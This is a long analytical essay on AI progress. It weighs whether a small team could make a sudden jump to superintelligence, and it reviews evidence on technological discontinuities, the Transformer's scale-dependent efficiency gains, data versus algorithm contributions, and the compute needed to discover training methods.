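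Greenblatt seems more persuasive, since a single useful combination would be enough to refute Byrnes. Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt noted that, by this comparison, language models would already be doing a large share of human work when the new method arrived, and its developers would use vast computing resources to overtake those models.

Byrnes's claim also gets easier to satisfy as language models improve. It covers only the distance from the first thing that language models can't do to superintelligence, and this distance shrinks with every ability they gain. Covering it in thirty person-years would be remarkable starting from the language models of 2020, but it would be less remarkable, and would change the world less abruptly, starting from models that already do most intellectual work.

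*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) returns to the question of efficiency. One view is that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a method allows, given their chips and data. Another is that many improvements remain, together worth several orders of magnitude, and that finding them takes thousands of person-years. Byrnes leans towards the first. He thinks a brain-like method would approach its limit even faster than language models did, because it wouldn't depend on collecting better training data and because researchers could quickly repeat experiments that need little compute. The second reason assumes that his low compute estimate is right. If Greenblatt is right that the early versions would need a giant cluster, each experiment would take a lot of compute and time.

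Greenblatt put the chance of the full scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI, at about 3%. He thought a less extreme jump, worth at least two years of normal progress, had about a 10% chance of happening before AI could fully automate AI research.

### How often technology makes such jumps

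Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake, at least where the breakthrough could have come many years earlier. He names a few exceptions, including the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. The bat and the suitcase are weak precedents for AI, because few people were trying to improve either, while companies have spent billions of dollars trying to improve AI.

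AI Impacts, a research group, searched for sudden jumps more systematically, starting from about ninety suggestions (*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, 2019). *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the time needed to send a message across the Atlantic. Ten events each advanced a clear trend by more than a century's worth of progress at its previous rate. Another 53 produced smaller or less certain jumps.

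About a third of the trends contained at least one of the large, clear jumps. This probably overstates how common they are, because the researchers chose many of the trends for looking jumpy. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those 12 met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the survey's author supposes, 8% of the technologies would qualify.

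The average trend in Grace's data had a large jump about once in a thousand years, which would give a 2.5% chance of one in any 25 years. But some of those trends include long periods in which hardly anything changed. Large jumps made up about 14% of total progress, and this figure is more relevant to a field that moves as fast as AI. It suggests that a large jump in AI would be unusual but not extremely rare.

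Few of the ten events look like the discovery of a cheap idea. Over about a thousand years, conventional explosives went from half to twice the power of TNT for their weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for their weight, but they required a project that cost $23 billion in 2018 dollars as well as new physics. High-temperature superconductors are a closer match. Physicists believed that theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, until a surprising class of ceramics raised the record temperature past 90 kelvin within about a year.

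The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none counted towards the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly far enough. The record speed then rose about fourfold at once. Brain-like AI might advance in a similar jump if it improved steadily in obscure experiments and nobody paid attention until it overtook language models.

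Neither of the two AI trends in the survey jumped substantially. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a short trend in image recognition. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo as a counterexample, which broke the trend in Go even though, in his view, it contained little new technology.

Byrnes answered the argument from rarity with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Solving it would bring a million-dollar prize and lasting fame, but nobody had done so. In his view, a proof could still exist, and it could even be simple. He wasn't sure that billions of dollars would have been enough to find one.

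Researchers proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026, seventeen months after Byrnes's post. His logical point still holds, because a proof existed during the more than 160 years when mathematicians failed to find one. But the hypothesis is no longer a good example of a problem that might resist almost any effort, since researchers proved it soon after companies had spent enormous sums on AI and applied it to mathematics.

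The proof also weakens another claim Byrnes made in 2025, that language models would help find the next paradigm only as ordinary research tools, much like Google. If AI can help settle a problem like this one, it might also find a learning algorithm that people have missed. Mathematics is easier in one respect, because a computer can check a finished proof, while researchers can check a learning algorithm only by training something with it. However, a discovery made this way would depend on the large data centres that Byrnes expects to be unnecessary.

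### When a new paradigm might arrive

Byrnes tends to say that the next paradigm is 5 to 25 years away, but that nobody knows. Alexander tried to calculate how long it will take in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026), which argues against people who aren't worried about AI because they think it needs a new paradigm first. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

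Suppose we come across a paradigm at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the paradigm is *a* years old, we will wait longer than *t* years for its successor only if this fraction is below *a*/(*a* + *t*), so

P(wait longer than t) = a/(a + t)

Alexander counts nine years since the Transformer. The chance of waiting more than three further years for a successor is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance of one within three years is 25%, and within nine years it is 50%. He counts sixteen years since modern deep learning began, which gives a 25% chance of something equally important within a little over five years.

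The formula gives very different answers for other landmarks on Alexander's list. If we take neural networks as about seventy years old and reasoning models as two, the chances of an equally important advance are as follows.

| An advance as important as | Age in years | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2 | 60% | 71% | 83% | 93% |
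| The Transformer | 9 | 25% | 36% | 53% | 74% |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 16% | 24% | 38% | 61% |
| Neural networks | 70 | 4% | 7% | 13% | 26% |

Using the formula therefore requires deciding how different the missing algorithm is. Alexander expects human-level AI to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. If Byrnes's algorithm would be as big a change as deep learning was, the formula gives it a 37% chance of arriving in his window of 5 to 25 years and a 39% chance of taking longer.

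The formula also uses only the paradigm's age. Alexander thinks the true wait will be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI is starting to contribute. But an advance as important as the Transformer might still leave AI well short of human abilities, so the 25% is not an estimate for human-like AI.

Alexander also argues that a new paradigm would probably continue the old trend. In the past, he says, new paradigms let scaling continue after older methods stopped turning extra compute into better results. Leading companies won't risk much on alternatives while language models keep improving. If progress stalls, they will spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, then resume progress from where language models stopped, at about the same rate. The compute for this already exists, whereas developers spent most of the five years between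 the Transformer and ChatGPT scaling up.

Byrnes would reject nearly every step. He expects the discovery to come from researchers who publish work on toy models, so the leading companies' willingness to take risks wouldn't matter. The new method would also have its own relation between compute and performance, which would not have to start at the level where language models stopped.

Grace's survey partly supports Byrnes on the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a paradigm that arrived with a jump would probably also change the speed of progress. Alexander's forecast is more likely to hold if companies adopt a new paradigm because it makes better use of their data centres, since they would notice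 it early and scale it up in the usual way.

### Others who think an idea is missing

Many researchers think language models lack something essential but don't expect a superintelligence that could run on a gaming graphics card. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first human-level AI may come from deep learning but not from language models, according to Alexander. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to come from deep learning combined with something else. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that today's models generalise far worse than people, and that AI was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. That leaves compute a larger role than Byrnes gives it.

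Some people think the missing piece is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training. A language model stores most of its knowledge in its weights, which normally stay fixed after training. Anything it learns later has to fit into its context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

Byrnes focused on this problem in an interview in February 2026. He had stopped predicting that language models would plateau, since a program can keep improving without becoming more general, as chess programs do. He admitted that the models' abilities would probably have surprised him if he had made a forecast. But he still thought they would never match people at building new ideas on other new ideas for years on end. People invented language, science and the modern economy over thousands of years without anyone giving them training data. Byrnes doubts that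 millions of language models in a sealed box could do anything similar in the same time.

The interviewer suggested a simple fix: have a second process take notes on what the model learns and retrain it every few days. Byrnes replied that something has to determine which changes to keep. There is no human text to imitate in a field that doesn't exist yet, and he expects models that train on their own conclusions to lock in their mistakes and get worse. This is a serious problem where nobody can easily tell good work from bad, but in mathematics and programming, a proof checker or tests can filter out many mistakes before the model learns from them.

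Nobody can run the sealed-box experiment, but Byrnes also proposed a smaller one. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a complicated programming language and kept it off the internet, he would use it better than an AI coding agent would.

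## The Transformer and the source of a decade's efficiency gains

The Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is probably the best candidate for a single idea that changed AI. Researchers can still train the design it replaced, so they can measure how much compute the Transformer saves.

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, and the most successful kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM processes a text one word at a time. After each word it updates a list of numbers, which is its only record of the text so far. It can't start on the 500th word until it has finished the 499th, so a chip that can do thousands of operations at once is idle much of the time. Information from the first word also has to survive hundreds of updates to affect the 500th. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer,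 which replaced recurrence with attention, an operation researchers had already added to recurrent networks. For each word, a Transformer scores how relevant every earlier word is, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the information stored for those words. During training, it can process all the words of a text at the same time, and any two words are a single step apart. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

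The Transformer clearly needed less compute in its first results. BLEU scores measure how closely a machine's translation matches human translations. In English-to-German translation, the smaller of the two Transformers scored 27.3 after training with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The best earlier system, a combination of several networks, scored 26.4 and took 23 times as much compute to train.

### Why one idea can be worth more on a larger computer

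A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given performance. If the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 20, the gain is 5. The gain can depend on how much compute people start with, though they often quote a single number for a method.

Suppose the reducible loss falls as A·C^(−a) with the old method and as B·C^(−b) with the new one. Call the gain f(C), so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Then

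B·(C/f(C))^(−b) = A·C^(−a)

and solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise, the gain changes with compute. With exponents of 0.05 for the old method and 0.06 for the new one, it grows as C^(1/6), where C is the old method's compute. A thousandfold increase in C makes the gain about 3.2 times as large, and a billionfold increase makes it about 32 times as large. In terms of the new method's compute, the gain grows with a power of b/a − 1, which is 0.2 in this example, so a thousandfold increase in that compute makes the gain about four times as large.

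Two methods can perform almost equally well in a small test and very differently in a large one, even though nobody has improved either of them. Since compute also grows over the years, someone tracking efficiency over that time could easily mistake the widening gap for a series of new discoveries.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

This may have happened with the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law with an extra term for publication year to results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, while training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years.

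They warned that this was a naive extrapolation. Nowhere in their data did they observe a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also estimated the Transformer's own gain at 7.2-fold, with a 95% range from 3.3 to 45.7, which would make it only about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. (Gains multiply, so their shares have to be worked out from logarithms. A 10-fold gain is half of a 100-fold one.)

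These figures may understate the Transformer's importance by making it look like one useful improvement among many. The formula was fitted on the assumption that a Transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, and that everything else improves at a steady yearly rate. If the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, most of that growth would appear in the fit as yearly improvement from other sources.

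Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most components made little difference:

- A newer activation function, the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave a 1.17-fold gain.
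- A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold.
- Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it gave 1.87-fold.
- AdamW, a common algorithm for adjusting the weights, gave 1.67-fold over the simpler method it replaced.
- The choice of schedule for how fast the weights change was worth less than 5%.

The combined gains were smaller still. The individual results predicted that reverting four components at once would reduce efficiency 3.55-fold, but the researchers measured only a 1.33-fold loss. An old part probably does worse in a modern model than it did among the other old parts it was designed to work with. Going from an LSTM to the modern Transformer improved efficiency 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts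 models (in which only part of the network runs for each token), the total gain at this scale stayed below 100-fold, less than 1% of the supposed 22,000-fold.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and compared their scaling laws. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.093 for the modern Transformer, and 0.089 for an older Transformer with the four components reverted. So the scaling curve steepened with the move to the Transformer, and the later refinements barely changed its slope.

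The gap between the designs therefore widens as the loss falls. At a reducible loss of 3.4, which a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute that notable models used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. This is close to the result of an independent comparison that Ho and colleagues cite, in which a Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute.

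At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level the researchers use for 2023, they can account for a gain of 3,360-fold.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

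Two changes make up 88% of the total. A 6.5-fold gap to the older estimate remains. It could come from better data, many small untested improvements, or errors in either figure.

### The balance between model size and data

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) advised spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following its formula would make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text.

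Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (weights). Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but was a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text. It did better on a large range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens of text per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher had trained on one or two tokens per parameter.

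This gain also grows with compute, although it comes from correcting a mistake. The two recommendations roughly agree at the scales Kaplan's team tested but diverge at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 7-fold at 10²³. Ho and colleagues had estimated a two- to fourfold gain for the largest models of their time. Both estimates assume that developers had been following the older advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they had.

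### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips. Their Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and their largest LSTM run took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 figure extends the Transformer's curve about five orders of magnitude beyond that, and the LSTM's curve even further. If the Transformer and the better balance together reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300, an LSTM would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²². That is nearly as much as GPT-4 took, and nobody has trained an LSTM at anything near that scale.

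Small errors in the exponents greatly change an estimate extrapolated this far. When the researchers made the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A cruder way of varying the difference gave a range from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two large changes still made up most of the total in every case, so the claim that a few changes dominate is much more secure than the figure of 3,360.

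Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the further problem that the way the gain depends on scale might itself change with scale. A difference between exponents that holds for tiny models might then shrink or disappear in large ones. According to the article, scale-dependence deserves to be taken seriously as an explanation, but one set of small experiments can't settle the matter.

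The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Each had a single layer. Two layers did worse at every size the researchers tried, but deeper networks might do better at larger sizes. In training, they passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time. Few people have published good settings for training large LSTMs, whereas developers have spent years tuning Transformers.

The choice to use training texts of only 128 tokens probably also favoured the LSTMs. Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs predict words near the beginning of a text as well as Transformers do but fall behind on later ones, so longer texts would probably have widened the gap.

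A network without attention can also have a steep curve. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with a redesigned LSTM that can be trained in parallel. Across 672 training runs of up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, the new design reached a lower loss than the Transformer for the same compute. Several of the researchers work for NXAI, a company that publishes the design's code, and the comparison used a fairly plain Transformer. Still, these runs were far larger than the ones behind the LSTM curve. They suggest that the older LSTM did badly because of its particular design, and that researchers might have solved its problems another way if the Transformer had not been invented.

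*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the experiments might even understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. One puts it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates disagree too much for the exact numbers to be reliable.

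### Progress without discoveries

If gains depend on scale, a measured rate of algorithmic progress is weak evidence of how often researchers discover something. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who invents nothing and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute. Two correct measurements of this developer's efficiency give different results. It improves by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but doesn't improve at all compared with an ordinary Transformer, over which they assume a constant twofold gain.

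The choice of baseline matters less over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare each new model with their own methods from about a year earlier. Compute grows only a few-fold in that time, so it can't inflate the measured gain by much. In an example with invented numbers, an apparent threefold gain falls to 2.5-fold once compute is held constant. This is a good reason not to dismiss recent company estimates, but it doesn't apply to the 22,000-fold figure, which covers nine years and includes the move away from LSTMs.

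The decade's efficiency gains would have been much smaller for someone whose compute never grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together might come to only about 20-fold. Moore's law, the trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, gives 32-fold over ten years. By that comparison, algorithms improved more slowly than hardware for people training small models.

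### How much came from better data

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the progress credited to algorithms came from better training data. Millidge thought that developers mostly made models larger and gave them more data from 2022 to 2024, but that new designs and training methods had begun to matter more by 2025. Ho and colleagues' method can't distinguish better algorithms from better data, because either could make a model learn more from each token.

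An experiment from September 2026 did separate them, at least for small models. The experimenters chose one published recipe for building and training a model, and one public collection of text, from each year between 2019 and 2025. They then trained a model with every recipe on every collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had recommended. The latest drew on a much larger part of the web, and its makers had trained a program to pick out pages that would improve a model.

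The experimenters used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because each collection has its own level of difficulty, which would have made loss a poor measure. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 raised efficiency 12.0-fold, and the change in recipes raised it 3.7-fold.

These gains don't multiply neatly either. Their product is 44-fold, but when the experimenters compared the full 2019 combination with the full 2025 one, they found an improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. They tuned few of the training settings, and the tests were noisy, so the ratio between data and recipes is more uncertain than the two precise figures suggest.

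The two sets of experiments attribute most of the gain to different sources, one to the Transformer and the other to data, mostly because they measured different things. The later experiment began in 2019 with a model that was already a Transformer, so it left out the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Their study held the data fixed, so it couldn't measure improvements in data. In both sets of experiments, later changes to the model brought only modest savings at small scale, 1.33-fold for four components in one and 3.7-fold for whole recipes in the other.

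The 12-fold gain from data may not explain the 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000, because the gain comes from test scores at 10¹⁹ FLOP and the gap from predicted losses at a thousand times as much compute. Gains from data may also shrink as models grow. A small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, while a large one can learn from a messy collection and may lose more from having less training text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helped at low compute but did harm once compute was high enough. If that holds generally, the Transformer's share of the total would be larger for the biggest models than for the small ones in either experiment.

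The experimenters still thought research on models had mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters of chips grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and chips can spend too long waiting for data. Solving these problems may save no operations in a small model, but without the solutions a large run might fail or take far too long.

A comparison in FLOP counts every operation equally, but an LSTM has to do many of its operations one after another. Even if an LSTM could match a Transformer by using 1,300 times the compute, its developers would have trouble keeping that many chips busy. The Transformer's practical advantage was therefore probably larger than its compute-equivalent gain.

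### What each account can claim

The size of the Transformer's efficiency gain supports the single-algorithm account. If the extrapolation is roughly right, this one design change improved efficiency more than all the other counted changes combined. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to need at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The Transformer may be a precedent for a saving that large, since a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would match an LSTM trained with 1.7 × 10²⁵. But the saving is large partly because the LSTM is such a poor starting point. The Transformer in this comparison would still have less training compute than GPT-3 had.

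Small experiments would also have shown the Transformer's advantage. It was already about eight times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a single graphics chip of 2017 could perform in a few minutes. Training AlexNet in 2012 took somewhat more than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and at 10¹⁷ the Transformer is almost 40 times as efficient by the fitted curves. So computers were fast enough for the Transformer to be useful at least five years before it was published. Its inventors trained their best model in only three and a half days on eight chips.

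However, researchers in 2012 lacked several of the Transformer's components as well as faster computers. The Transformer combined attention, which translation researchers introduced in 2014, with the Adam training algorithm (2014), shortcuts between layers (2015), and a method for keeping the numbers in each layer in a stable range (2016). This is much closer to Besiroglu's picture, in which the last step looks simple because other people have already supplied the parts. It only partly supports him, because he also expects compute to have been important in finding those parts.

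The stepwise account better explains what happened afterwards. An eightfold saving in a small experiment is useful, but it wouldn't have changed the world. The saving grew to perhaps a thousandfold only because developers kept training larger models. The correction to the balance between model size and data also fits this account. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that attributes the original error partly to the small models Kaplan's team used, so in that case small experiments led to the wrong answer. The same work also attributes the error to mistakes that more compute wouldn't have fixed, such as leaving some parameters out of the count.

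Forethought argues that growing compute makes such methods easier to discover, because their advantage becomes too large to miss. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version would now beat an LSTM by a huge margin. That seems right, but it mainly suggests that compute limits how long such an idea can go undiscovered, and a clever group could still find it much earlier.

A new method with a steeper curve would therefore help the companies with the most compute more than anyone else, even if a small group discovered it. The small group would stay ahead, as Byrnes expects, only if the method had an enormous advantage at low compute, which the Transformer didn't have.

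## How much compute it took to discover the methods in use

Discovering the Transformer took very little compute. If most methods in today's models took as little to discover, the growth of compute can't have helped much in finding them. Besiroglu and Erdil instead expect that laboratories find more methods because they have more chips for experiments.

### Thirty-six methods from two open models

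Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, worked out how much compute it took to discover individual methods. Barnett listed 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their direct predecessors. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were two of the best open models when they came out, and their developers published long accounts of how they trained them. For each method, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. Barnett also recorded how fast the hardware was, since some methods need a large machine for only a few minutes.

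| Method | Purpose | Compute for all experiments in the paper (FLOP) | Hardware speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Network design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| AdamW (2018) | Adjusts the weights | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | not given |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers in each layer in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
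| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the memory for training among many chips | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Runs attention faster | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |

The eight chips used to train the models in the original Transformer paper were together less than a tenth as fast as one H100. At the prices Greenblatt used for a human lifetime's worth of training, repeating every experiment in the paper would cost less than $30.

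Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations to discover. Several of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers know the trained model will come out the same and need only a few training steps to check that the new version runs faster or fits in memory. But those few steps may require many chips, as they did for ZeRO, which a student with one chip couldn't have tested properly.

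For the other methods, the compute used in the original paper grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% range from 1.86 to 3.38. Chip operations per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers' spending on a typical method also nearly doubled each year. The compute for the largest training runs grew faster, at about fourfold a year. If both rates held for ten years, the experiments behind a typical new method would shrink about a hundredfold as a share of the largest run, which weakens the support that their growing compute seems to give the stepwise account.

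Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute. About half of the methods took no more compute to develop than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and that was less than a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Researchers limited to eight H100 GPUs could also have developed about half of the methods.

Erdil claimed in an essay that most important software innovations take experiment compute to find and that they work only at large scales. Barnett's figures make this hard to accept for the first discovery of many pretraining methods. The figures fit better with the possibility that growing compute gives people a reason to look for methods they could have found with less.

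If the trend continues, by 2028 the median method that needs real experiments will take about 10²⁴ FLOP to discover, and the median hardware used will be about 1,000 H100s. At Greenblatt's prices, 10²⁴ FLOP costs around $700,000, which is affordable for a small company but not for most university groups.

### What the papers leave out

Published experiments are mostly the ones that worked. Barnett treats the totals as a lower limit on the compute that researchers used, because they leave out failures and early exploration. If unpublished attempts at the Transformer had used thirty times as much compute as the published ones, the total would have been about 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what it took to train GPT-2. So counting failures could greatly raise the compute totals for the least demanding discoveries and still leave them within a small group's reach, but it could matter more for methods that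 were already near the limit of what a small group could do.

Barnett counts the paper that introduced a method but leaves out later work showing that it still helps in big models, which is probably a larger omission. DeepMind, for example, trained Chinchilla to test its corrected formula for balancing model size and data. By the usual rule of six operations per weight and token, this took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, some 15,000 times as much as all the experiments in the Transformer paper. DeepMind had already worked out the formula from smaller runs, but a developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a model wants to know whether a formula holds at full size, and earlier advice based on small models had turned out to be wrong.

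A method has to be tested at large scale before it becomes useful at the frontier. Many ideas do well in small tests, and a laboratory with few chips cannot tell which of them will still work at larger scale. Compute might therefore limit how many ideas a laboratory can confirm more than how many it can think of.

The catalogue also counts every method equally, so a slight change to how the weights adjust counts as much as the Transformer, which accounted for far more of the decade's gain in efficiency. Each compute total covers only one paper, so the Transformer's total leaves out the earlier research on attention and training algorithms that it combined.

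Closed laboratories may work differently, and outsiders can see very little of what they do. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, got unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If the best methods since about 2023 are secret and took enormous experiments to find, nobody could learn that from papers about open models.

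The figures may also overstate how much compute was needed. Researchers who have a cluster use it, and they might have reached the same conclusion with fewer or smaller runs. Barnett expects that people with less compute would stop unpromising experiments earlier and look for different kinds of methods.

### What a leading laboratory spends on experiments

Unlike papers, spending figures cover failures and secret work. By one estimate, about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final runs of released models. The estimate depends on several assumptions and is based on financial documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024 and that journalists saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years,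 which makes the full research cost for 2024 $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion.

It then estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives about $130 million, and the high ones about $1.2 billion. Even the high estimate is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so the conclusion that final runs took a minority of the compute is fairly safe.

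The other $4.5 billion would have paid for roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, even with chips idle much of the time. That is about 25 million times the total for the Transformer paper. Some of this compute went to generating training data and to models that OpenAI never released, and nobody has published a figure for experiments alone. But even a small part of the total could be far larger than anything in Barnett's table. OpenAI evidently thought the compute was worth the money, though that doesn't show how many new methods came from it.

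If companies run experiments to find out what works, a company that copies the leaders should need fewer of them. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax put a larger share of its spending into final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was only slightly larger than OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Three companies are too few to tell whether followers need fewer experiments.

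### Whether research labour can replace compute

If compute limits discovery, hiring more researchers without buying more chips should bring little extra progress. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this using data on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024 (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025).

Their measure, the elasticity of substitution (σ), is the percentage by which a firm raises its ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1, meaning each can replace much of the other, and complements if σ is below 1, meaning more of one is of little use without more of the other. If σ is zero, a firm needs them in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

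Suppose compute and labour start out equally important, and a laboratory gets ten times as much compute with the same staff. At σ = 2.58, its effective research effort rises 4.6-fold. At σ = 0.5, it rises only 1.8-fold, and no amount of extra compute could double it. The results are the same if the laboratory instead gets ten times as many researchers with the same compute.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. The simpler way assumes that research uses raw compute. A firm that minimises its costs will then follow the equation

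ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, L the number of researchers, w their wage and r the price of compute. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms bought so much more of it per employee that wages fell as a share of their research spending. The estimate came out at 2.58, so compute and labour look like good substitutes.

The alternative assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The relevant quantity is then K/T, where T is the compute used to train those models, because research compute divided by the cost of one frontier training run gives the number of such runs a firm can afford. The equation becomes

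ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln T

Models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Firms nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute. In this version, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

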